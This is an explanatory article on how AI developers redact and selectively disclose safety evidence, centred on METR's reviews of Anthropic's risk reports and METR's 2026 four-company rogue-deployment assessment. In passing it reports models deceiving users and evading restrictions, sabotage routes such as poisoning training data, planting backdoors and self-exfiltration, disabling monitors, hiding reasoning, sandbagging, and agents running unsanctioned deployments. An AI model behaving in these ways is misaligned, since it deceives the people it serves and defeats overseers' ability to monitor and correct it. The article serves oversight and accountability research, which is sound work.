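# Redaction and selective disclosure of AI safety evidence

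## What gets withheld, from whom and why

AI safety evidence consists of the test results, incident records and written arguments that people use to judge how dangerous an AI model is. The companies that build the models hold most of it, and they often give different readers different versions. Redaction means removing text or data from a document before a given reader sees it, whether or not the gap is marked. Selective disclosure is the broader practice of choosing which evidence each reader gets. Drug makers, banks and carmakers have long done both. In AI, the practice became openly disputed in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and ChatGPT, publicly supported editorial freedom for outside evaluators, but both also sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

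Developers know much more about their models than outsiders do, including what data went into them, what safety problems came up during development, and how they performed on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, lists these among the facts that outsiders lack and treats the imbalance as separate from the gaps in the science itself. Even if there were a perfect method for measuring risk, a regulator would still need access to the measurements.

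### The documents and their readers

The most familiar document is the system card (also called a model card or model report), which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, behaviour and safeguards. A risk report goes further, presenting the developer's argument about how much risk its models pose and the evidence for it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, it publishes a risk report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The report must also cover certain models that only Anthropic's staff use. Outsiders cannot buy access to those models to test them, so gaps in the report are harder to fill from other sources.

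Both documents draw on rawer material, such as evaluation results. An evaluation result is a test score together with the conditions that produced it: the tasks, the tools the model had, and how hard the testers tried to draw out its full ability (elicitation). The score means little without these conditions, but reports often omit them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked several developers' reports on chemical and biological risk against a reporting standard and found that all of them were weak on examples of the test material and on detailed lists of elicitation conditions.

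Incident logs record what went wrong in testing or use. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) mentions models that tried to deceive users, evade restrictions or get into other computer systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, wants outsiders to analyse such internal incidents. The questions it proposes for that analysis in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* include whether training may have suppressed the signs of worse behaviour. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that, for now, companies largely decide how, when and what to report.

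Some readers see much more of this material than others. Anthropic promises to show the final, unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest of its regular staff. Overseers are anyone outside the developer with a role in checking its safety claims, including evaluators, auditors, regulators and legislatures. Some overseers get a single document to comment on, while others get far more. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Confidential disclosure means giving full information to an overseer who must not publish it. The public sees the least, usually only what the developer and the overseer have agreed to publish.

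A developer can therefore remove material from both its own report and the evaluator's. It can do the latter through publication review, a developer's right to read an evaluator's text before it appears and to ask for or require changes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto all of it, but did neither. The public knows this because the review opens with a redaction summary statement, a note on whether material was removed and whether the conclusions depend on it.

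### One result, withheld in five ways

In an invented example, a developer gives its new model 400 coding tasks while a monitoring program watches for misbehaviour, and counts how often the model switches the monitor off. The version meant for release does so in 12 of the 400 trials, or 3%. The developer then trains the model for another week with a secret method and repeats the test, and the model switches the monitor off in 60 of 400 trials, or 15%. Staff already use this second version inside the company, and the developer's published policy calls for extra safeguards above 10%.

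The second result is material, because it could change a reader's conclusion or decision: anyone who knows only the first would think no extra safeguards were due. (Courts and accountants have worked out stricter tests of materiality for company accounts.)

With a marked redaction, the public report shows the 3% followed by a black bar labelled "second test condition, removed to protect trade secrets". Readers can't see the 15%, but they know something was removed and can ask an evaluator who has seen it whether it would change their conclusions. Anthropic commits to disclosing each redaction in its risk reports and says it will aim to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

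A vaguer paraphrase, such as "further training affected the rate", is true but useless to a reader who wants to compare the rate with the 10% limit. But paraphrase can also be the best of the five. "After further training the rate passed our safeguard threshold" gives a safety reader nearly everything they need without revealing anything about the method. So the harm depends on which detail the writer leaves vague. Sometimes no harmless wording exists. Some of the cuts to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were hard even to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

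In an unmarked omission, the report gives the 3% result and does not mention the second test. Every sentence in it is correct, and outsiders do not ask about the second test because they do not know it exists. They also find it hard to tell such an omission from thin work. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes OpenAI for stating that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats without explaining how it got from its test results to that judgment, or what results would have changed its mind. Readers cannot know whether OpenAI left out a fuller argument or never wrote one. Evaluators can leave unmarked gaps too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR explicitly noted a redaction only where it thought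 the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

Refusal of access takes effect earlier, before the test is run. In the invented case, the evaluator asks to test the further-trained version, the developer declines, and the evaluator tests the release version, finds about 3% and publishes an honest paper. The paper contains no redactions, so a count of redactions would rate this as the most open of the five cases. Ruberry (2026) reported a real refusal in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, writing that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Access to the model alone may not be enough either. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluator also needs background information about the system. In the invented case, an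 evaluator who did not know about the extra week of training would not think to ask for the second version.

The last way is delay. The developer publishes both numbers in full, but four months late, after its staff have relied on the riskier version all that time. Until a late document appears, nobody outside can tell whether it will ever be published. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on the danger of losing control of its models, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Deadlines help only if someone can tell when they begin. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, so the period starts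 only when the company itself makes that finding.

### The usual reasons, and readers who have promised secrecy

Anthropic's policy gives a non-exhaustive list of four grounds for redacting public risk reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. In practice, five reasons recur, and a confidentiality agreement with the reader weakens some more than others.

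Protecting trade secrets is the most common reason for withholding evidence. A training method has commercial value only while rivals lack it, and publication gives it to all of them. An evaluator under contract does not publish the method, so the remaining concern is that its staff will take what they learn to competitors. Reuters reported that developers had this concern, and that the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such measures govern evaluators' conduct and give no ground for hiding a test result from them.

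A developer may also withhold information to avoid speeding up its rivals. This argument resembles the trade-secret one but appeals to the public's interest rather than the company's. If AI progress is already dangerously fast, publishing a way to speed it up harms everyone. Anthropic gave this reason for its cuts to the METR study of research acceleration, describing them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The argument has real weight against publication. It is about as strong as the trade-secret argument against sharing the information with a reader who will keep it confidential, since the harm again requires a leak.

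Misuse and security are reasons to withhold text that an attacker could use. A risk report may contain a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, a step in making a pathogen, or the blind spots of a monitoring program. A trustworthy evaluator will not exploit these details and often needs them to judge whether the safeguards work. But each extra copy gives attackers another target, and a stolen copy could do lasting damage. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models from it in March of that year. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information, and it treated both events as near-misses. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased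 model, and they discuss it by codename. Some proposals go further with structured access, which lets evaluators work with the material without receiving a copy.

Privacy can require redaction even when the developer and evaluator have a contract, because a user whose conversation appears in an incident log has not agreed to its disclosure. Export controls, national security rules and promises to business partners can also bind the developer, whoever the reader is. Removing names usually does little to hinder an evaluator, since a name rarely matters to the size of a risk.

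Most of the usual reasons for withholding evidence therefore weigh against publishing it, but only weakly against disclosing it confidentially. Anthropic comes close to conceding this in its own policy. When it puts a risk report through full external review, it cuts from the reviewer's copy only what it must to obey the law or keep its legal rights, and a footnote rules out redacting something "merely because it is sensitive or to reduce the risk of a leak".

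Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI risk, doubts that trusted readers are enough. An accountant can apply settled rules to private books, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on a developer's alignment tests may only show that the model learned to game them during training. An evaluator's private verdict is then one expert's opinion, and other researchers cannot improve on the method without seeing the evidence. Confidential disclosure therefore has a drawback even when the evaluator is honest and able, though Cotra's argument does not defeat the case for keeping a pathogen recipe secret.

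### Four questions to ask of every case

The word "transparency" runs together several powers that different people can hold:

1. Who sees the full version?
2. Who chooses the cuts?
3. Who judges whether the cuts are material?
4. Who settles a disagreement?

When a developer publishes a system card that no outsider has checked, the answer to all four questions is the developer. Under Anthropic's policy for risk reports, the answers are split unevenly among several parties. Employees, the board and, in a full external review, an outside reviewer see the complete report or nearly all of it, but Anthropic chooses what to cut.

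Materiality comes up twice. First, the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body with a part in Anthropic's governance) must decide whether the public version is "significantly redacted", which means that its readers could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the company's conclusions. If one of them finds that it is, and the company also concludes that a model the report covers has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, the policy requires Anthropic to hold a full external review. Anthropic must also arrange an external review of all or part of a risk report whenever the Trust requests one, though that review may be private. Materiality comes up again when the reviewer gives an opinion on the redactions, covering their scope, the reasons for them, their balance between Anthropic's interests and society's,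 and whether any is material to the reviewer's own disagreements with the report. That last test can miss redactions that matter to the public. In the invented case, a reviewer who agreed with the developer that 15% was tolerable would have no disagreement to which the cut could be material, even though many members of the public might have drawn the opposite conclusion.

The policy barely addresses the fourth question. The chief executive and the policy's officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. A reviewer who objects may publish the objection if it reveals no confidential information, but the policy names nobody to settle disputes over what counts as confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a stronger role for outsiders, with auditors reading the unredacted material and attesting that the public redactions are reasonable. It also acknowledges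 that access in practice still depends on the developer's discretion.

Letting the developer answer the third question has an obvious advantage, because nobody else knows the content as well. Its engineers ran the tests, so they know which runs they abandoned and whether the 15% came from the training method or from a fault in the monitor. They can also tell which sentence would let a rival reproduce the method, which an outsider might easily misjudge.

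The developer that decides what to redact also bears the consequences of what the evidence shows. Evidence of a serious risk can oblige it to add safeguards, and may delay a release or prompt questions from regulators. Reuters noted that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings. These pressures can lead employees to redact too much even when they act in good faith. Colleagues will notice if an employee gives a competitor valuable information by removing too little, but nobody complains about excessive redactions because the people who lost the information don't know what it was. Redaction is hardest when the same sentence contains both a secret and evidence of risk. According to a person with knowledge of past dealings quoted by Reuters, this overlap has led to arguments and redactions.

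Evaluators also have interests, though weaker ones. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it uses access and computing credits from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them, and an evaluator who often says that a developer's redactions are material may worry about not being invited back.

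## METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage and misalignment risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to judge the arguments and redactions in a report on whether its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 might sabotage the people relying on them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for obligations that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy might later create. Anthropic published the report on 28 October 2025, along with one review by its own staff and another by METR. METR reviewed further reports in March, May and October 2026, and the terms of its reviews changed over time.

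Anthropic defined sabotage risk as the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". (A misaligned model pursues ends its developer did not intend.) The company examined nine routes to such an outcome, including a model poisoning its successors' training data, planting back doors in code, or copying itself out of the company's control. It argued that the risk was very low based on three general claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or the evidence of its actions on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one conversation to the next.

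### How the 2025 review worked

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the review worked. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft with its proposed redactions and replacement text. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, and later with the rest of METR's core staff. METR could comment publicly on the argument and the redactions if it disclosed nothing confidential. It also received a draft of the internal review, unredacted samples from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to determine that Opus 4 fell below one of its thresholds for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about what Apollo had seen when it tested an early version of the model.

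METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. It had used a similar list with OpenAI for GPT-5. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently lower its scores on dangerous abilities. Another was that developers had never seen the model "play dumb" in tests during training. A third concerned whether training had ever penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating in the reasoning it sets down before it answers. A catch-all assumption was that Anthropic was withholding nothing else that researchers would consider essential for putting an upper limit on the model's dangerous autonomous abilities.

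The catch-all assumption matters most for unmarked omissions, because a company that confirms it after leaving something out of a report has lied, which the omission alone would not have been enough to establish. METR also asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. The public can read the ten assumptions but not the answers, and METR could not reveal which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

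To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them and so could not simply repeat them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge and allowed METR to contact them, and other employees, in private. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring, but one employee probably has first-hand knowledge of only a small part of what the ten assumptions about training and testing cover.

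METR followed up on five subjects:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring programs
- a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of the model
- how much more computing had gone into each model than into the last
- training pressure on the written reasoning
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it

On whistleblowing, Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its policy relating to sabotage. It also supplied evidence about the monitors. METR considered testing the monitors with its own examples of bad behaviour, but decided after consulting Anthropic's researchers that these examples did not match what the monitors were meant to detect.

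### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to assess the redactions in four respects, and METR gave a finding on each.

METR called Anthropic's redactions relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which readers of the public version could not have verified themselves.

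*Justification* is whether the reviewer agrees with the company's public reasons for withholding text. Anthropic gave two reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that the missing text fell under them.

The *balancing test* weighs the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. METR thought the balance was reasonable. In each case, its impression was that the benefit of disclosure to transparency or safety would be "marginal or negative".

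*Materiality*, as Anthropic framed it, asks whether any redaction is material to the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report.

The hardest case for these tests was an estimate of effective compute, which measures how much computation a model's training would have taken if methods had never improved. For example, if a company used three times as much hardware as before and its methods became twice as efficient, effective compute would grow sixfold. Models tend to become more capable as effective compute grows. Part of Anthropic's argument was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose behaviour people already knew. A modest increase in effective compute would support that argument, while a huge one would leave room for abilities that nobody had yet noticed. Competitors could also learn a good deal about Anthropic's training from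 the estimate.

METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing information. In the final version, Anthropic said it had given METR an estimate of the scale-up and some details on how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1, but it published neither. METR concluded that withholding both was appropriate and that these were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment of the report's claims.

Those two findings are compatible, since a fact can matter a great deal to readers and still be too damaging to publish. But on this point readers have only METR's judgment to go on, and METR was "not able to directly verify" the estimates. When METR asked how Anthropic had calculated them, the company at first told it a little about the method. It later explained how it estimated the gains from better algorithms and whether Opus 4's final score on a coding test fitted the trend from early in its training.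 Checks like these can expose bad arithmetic or an implausible method, but they are much less likely to catch a wrong figure at the start of the calculation. METR disclosed its reliance on Anthropic in an appendix, some way from the passage that endorses the redaction.

METR also went further than the fourth test required. The test covers only redactions that are material to a disagreement. METR agreed with the claim that the redacted estimate supported, so a reviewer applying the test literally could have left the estimate out. METR reported it anyway, because it considered whether the redaction was material to its assessment as a whole. Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps the narrower wording.

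### What the questions changed

The most useful result of the 2025 review was a revision unrelated to any redaction. Anthropic had indicated in its checklist answers that it put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

Monitors read a model's written reasoning to catch it planning something it shouldn't. If training punishes a model whenever it writes about cheating, it may learn to stop writing about cheating but keep doing it. Anthropic's second claim, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, therefore depended partly on how it had trained the model. METR thought that a model might hide bad aims by never putting them into words, especially after this kind of training, and that the second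 claim did not cover such simple concealment. This disagreement slightly lowered METR's confidence in the overall conclusion, but METR still thought significant sabotage risk was unlikely because Opus 4 was not very capable.

None of the four tests could have caught the mistake, because they apply to removed text and the mistake was an inaccurate answer to a question. Anthropic appears to have made an honest error, since it found the evidence against its first answer itself. This suggests the process can work when a developer acts in good faith. It is much less clear what follow-up questions would achieve with a developer that knew its first answer was false.

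An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with the report, and the published review listed 9 and 3. METR counted an issue as significant if it cast meaningful doubt on a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion. The drop shows that review improved the report before publication, but it doesn't measure exactly how many issues were fixed, since some of the final issues were new and Anthropic had also dealt with points that METR raised in conversation. One of the three significant issues in the published review was that Anthropic had not explained how it decided that sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data would be complex. METR thought that existing models might be capable of both if Anthropic took no precautions.

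Fixing problems early keeps the public from learning how weak the first draft was. METR handled this better in March 2026, when it published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, the one it received on 11 February and the revision it received on 3 March. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the first review because it covered the report as originally received. An appendix lists everything METR dropped because of the revision, including two significant issues and six minor ones.

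### Redacted passages and private letters

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February version, counted five redacted passages, each with a footnote giving a reason. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR thought most of these labels were fair but found that one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It did think the company could release some of the information in one passage with little harm, but it could not say publicly what that information was.

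In this review, what Anthropic told METR privately mattered more than the redacted passages. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and the answers led it to withdraw three issues and downgrade others. For example, Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for anything that might reward a model for seeking power. METR at first raised a significant issue with the information about this scan. It reduced the issue to a minor one after Anthropic privately shared further results and said that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand.

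SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic privately told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

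Readers know about these exchanges because METR marked where private information had influenced it. But METR "did not conduct a review of the appropriateness" of leaving each piece of that information out of the report. The four tests covered five marked passages. A larger body of evidence, some of which changed METR's mind, went untested because it had never been in the report.

The gap mattered for Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it closely resembled its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and ability. After hearing privately what had changed in scale and training, and looking at its own rather uncertain measurements, METR concluded that the changes were too large for the older model's good behaviour to offer strong assurance about the new one. The private information weakened Anthropic's case, whereas private information about scale had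 supported it in 2025. The information was also material to a disagreement, as the fourth test requires, but the test did not apply because it had come in correspondence. During publication review, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about these changes. It reported the rewording and said that none of its major conclusions depended on what it had removed.

### A miscounted survey

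In May 2026 METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on whether its models could automate research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to Anthropic, no participant believed the model met the threshold.

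Five of the sixteen had at first answered that such a replacement was likely or already possible, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR knew this in March, when its review repeated Anthropic's mistaken account that all five had then changed their answers to no. While preparing its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR did not accept that as grounds for counting a missing answer as a no.

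A more serious weakness was that the lowest probability an employee could choose on the questionnaire was "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero. A reader who hadn't seen the form would naturally take "none of the participants believed" as much stronger evidence than it was. The survey also opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold, and one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR worried that this wording nudged employees towards low answers.

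METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". On that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Its own tests persuaded it, along with months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research.

METR reached its harshest verdict on Anthropic's evidence in its review of this section, where Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any redactions. The section relied heavily on internal test suites, internal monitoring and the survey, and METR did not assess whether omitting that material was appropriate.

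Outside commentators face the same difficulty with later reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed the August 2026 edition for revealing a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, and was moderately reassured, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

### Whether the company's chosen reviewer can vouch for the cuts

Anthropic checked each of these reviews before publication. In 2025 it did so under a mutual confidentiality agreement, which METR considered reasonable given what it had seen. Both sides informally understood that Anthropic would look for leaks, not approve conclusions about safety. In March and May 2026 Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR attributed this to the process still being a pilot and hoped to remove it. Anthropic did not veto any of the four reviews.

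A veto can make a reviewer cautious even if it is never used. METR had some protection because Anthropic allowed it to say publicly, throughout the March and May reviews, that it was reviewing the report, so people could have asked why if a review had not appeared. METR could also disclose any redactions to its own text. A reviewer might still soften its tone to keep a good relationship, which is harder to rule out. METR stated in 2025 that publication review had changed neither its tone nor its conclusions, but readers have no independent evidence of this.

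Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small and too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

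The point about authority is correct, since METR could recommend that Anthropic summarise a redaction or recount a survey but could not compel it to do either. The charge of closeness fits less well with the May review, in which METR told the public that Anthropic's main evidence did not support the company's conclusion. METR still accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews up to May 2026, but a captured reviewer would be expected to do that, and so would an independent one if the models really were safe. Public experience with a model helps to distinguish these two cases. In March METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. There is no such experience for a model that only Anthropic's staff use, so readers depend far more on the reviewer and on what the company chose to show it.

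Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now requires a full external review in some cases, but only if the public report is "significantly redacted". The 2025 report probably would not have met that condition. METR called its redactions small and found the public evidence strong enough to support the main conclusion and to let readers assess whether they agreed. Yet the redacted estimate of effective compute was material, so a company can make a material redaction without triggering a compulsory review. In a full review, the policy now guarantees the reviewer access to nearly all the redacted text, which METR had in 2025 only by agreement. Anthropic has kept adjusting these rules, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to both redaction and review since the previous edition.

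On 20 October 2026, METR published its review of that August report's misalignment section. The review was more limited than the earlier ones. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic's feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, but this is less impressive because reviewers who have seen little beyond the report have less confidential information to disclose.

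METR expected different terms in future, and Anthropic had by then announced them. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators would work inside the company and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. Anthropic also said it expects evaluators, among other things, to hold no equity in the company they assess. However, it kept the right to redact. In November 2026, after METR's most in-depth look inside the company so far, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

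## The 2026 risk assessment of four AI companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, assessed whether AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment" between 16 February and 16 March 2026, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR used this evidence to make its own argument, whereas its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports had commented on arguments written by Anthropic. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a serious effort to shut it down.

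METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) set out the plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, then combine the results into a public report on the industry. The advocacy newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* points out that by the time a company releases a model, agents running on it may have been doing the company's own research for months. These agents' permissions and monitoring depend on the company, so nobody can learn about them by testing the model.

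### From private answers to a public report

METR collected evidence and wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. That report runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a near-final draft to notify them, without asking for their approval. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

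No company could veto the public report, but Anthropic could veto METR's 2026 reviews of its risk reports, including the later review by Jurkovic and colleagues.

The companies therefore controlled which facts METR could publish, but not what it concluded. For example, if a company told METR privately that its monitors check only 30% of what its agents do, it could keep that figure out of the report, but it had no right to stop METR from concluding that the monitoring had serious gaps. Readers would then get an honest conclusion without the best evidence for it.

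Companies also shaped the evidence before anyone redacted it. Cotra (2026), who ran the exercise for METR, describes the process in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Every question to a company had to be obviously relevant to misalignment risk, so METR had to know the structure of its argument before it saw the evidence. It could ask about specific worries, such as whether a model's design let it think in "neuralese", a form of internal reasoning that people cannot read as they read English. (All four companies said that theirs did not.) But METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, though investigators find unforeseen problems through open questions like that. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them.

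*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* quotes three public answers about how much the companies rely on AI. Anthropic reported that AI wrote "a large percentage" of its code, Google reported that it used AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code", and OpenAI reported that such assistance was "embedded in day-to-day R&D workflows". Anthropic's answer is a share of code, Google's is a share of work, and OpenAI's gives no quantity. Readers can't use these answers to compare the companies or to check a year later whether the reliance has grown.

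Secrecy also affected METR's own thinking. For months, until the companies finished redacting, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the material behind the report. Cotra writes that "a whole host of new considerations and framings" came up once the team could talk to a wider range of peers.

### What the redaction statement covered

In a redaction summary at the start of the report, METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions" from any participating company. The statement left room for other cuts, because METR flagged a cut only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called "a subjective judgment call". METR acknowledged that the companies had removed a number of "interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims, and that it had not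 flagged these cuts.

Those cuts were unmarked omissions, although anyone who read METR's explanation knew that some existed. The trouble with the rule is that it measures importance by METR's conclusions and not by the reader's. Evidence for something METR already believes will seldom change METR's mind, so its removal will seldom count as important. Suppose METR knows of ten cases in which agents deceived their users, and the companies remove the six most striking. METR has seen all ten and is as sure as before. A sceptic sees the four weakest cases and may well remain a sceptic. Each of the six cuts may also look minor when METR considers it alone. (The four tests that METR applied to Anthropic's redactions in 2025 also judged materiality from the reviewer's side.)

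Readers could still hold METR to its statement. If a leaked document showed that a company had hidden a decisive fact without a flag, METR would have to explain why it had told the public otherwise. METR's terms later improved on one point. For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, it had the right to disclose whether the company had used its redaction rights at all.

### Leaving without a trace

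A company could withdraw from the pilot for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and if it withdrew, the public would never learn that it had taken part. METR wrote the private reports before the companies gave that approval, so a company could read METR's findings before deciding whether to withdraw.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 companies take part and METR makes damaging findings about 20 of them. Half of those 20 leave and the rest of the companies stay. The report then covers 90 companies, 10 of which have damaging findings. Every sentence about the 90 may be correct, but readers will think the problem affects about 11% of companies instead of 20%. In general, if a share p of the companies has damaging findings and a share q of those leaves, the share in the report is p(1 − q)/(1 − pq).

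Companies with nothing to hide may leave as well, because their lawyers object or the work takes too long. The distortion depends on how much more often the companies with damaging findings leave:

| Companies with damaging findings that leave | Other companies that leave | Share with damaging findings in the report |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% |
| 50% | None | 11% |
| 90% | None | 2% |
| 50% | 25% | 14% |
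| 50% | 50% | 20% |

Publishing the number of companies that left, even without their names, would help a great deal. If readers knew that 10 of 100 companies had left, and saw damaging findings about 10 of the remaining 90, they could work out that between 10 and 20 of the original 100 had such problems.

METR's report covers four companies, too few for percentages to mean much. Because companies could leave silently, five could have started and the one with the worst findings could have left, so that the public read only about the other four. No public evidence suggests that this happened, but silent exit is designed to leave none. METR can't easily fix this by announcing when nobody has left, because it plans to repeat the exercise, and if it made no such announcement after a later round, readers would guess that a company had left.

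There is still a decent argument for allowing silent exit. A company that fears a public exit may refuse to join, in which case the report still omits it and METR learns nothing about it. Silent exit is worth its drawbacks if it brings in companies that would otherwise have refused and that then stay to the end. Nobody outside METR and the companies can tell whether it did so here.

The selection also affects METR's two main conclusions differently. The finding that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment would stand even if the company with the worst findings had left, because the danger across the industry would then be greater than the report suggests. The more reassuring finding, that agents could not have made such a deployment robust, is harder to extend to companies that METR did not write about.

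### What METR held back

METR disclosed most of these weaknesses itself. It wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this had influenced the design of the pilot, including silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It had "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR still stood by its conclusions, but conceded that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

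METR lists the dropped claims among the effects of its relationships with the companies. Dropping them seems harmless, since a careful editor would cut any claim that was both shaky and irrelevant, but their inclusion in that list raises the question of whether METR was as quick to cut shaky claims that favored the companies.

The high bar for contesting redactions is more serious. Each company chose what to redact, and only METR judged whether the redactions mattered. If METR disagreed with a redaction, it could argue against it and flag it, but the company had the final say over its non-public information. Nobody else outside the company knew enough to object, so any redaction that METR did not contest went unchallenged.

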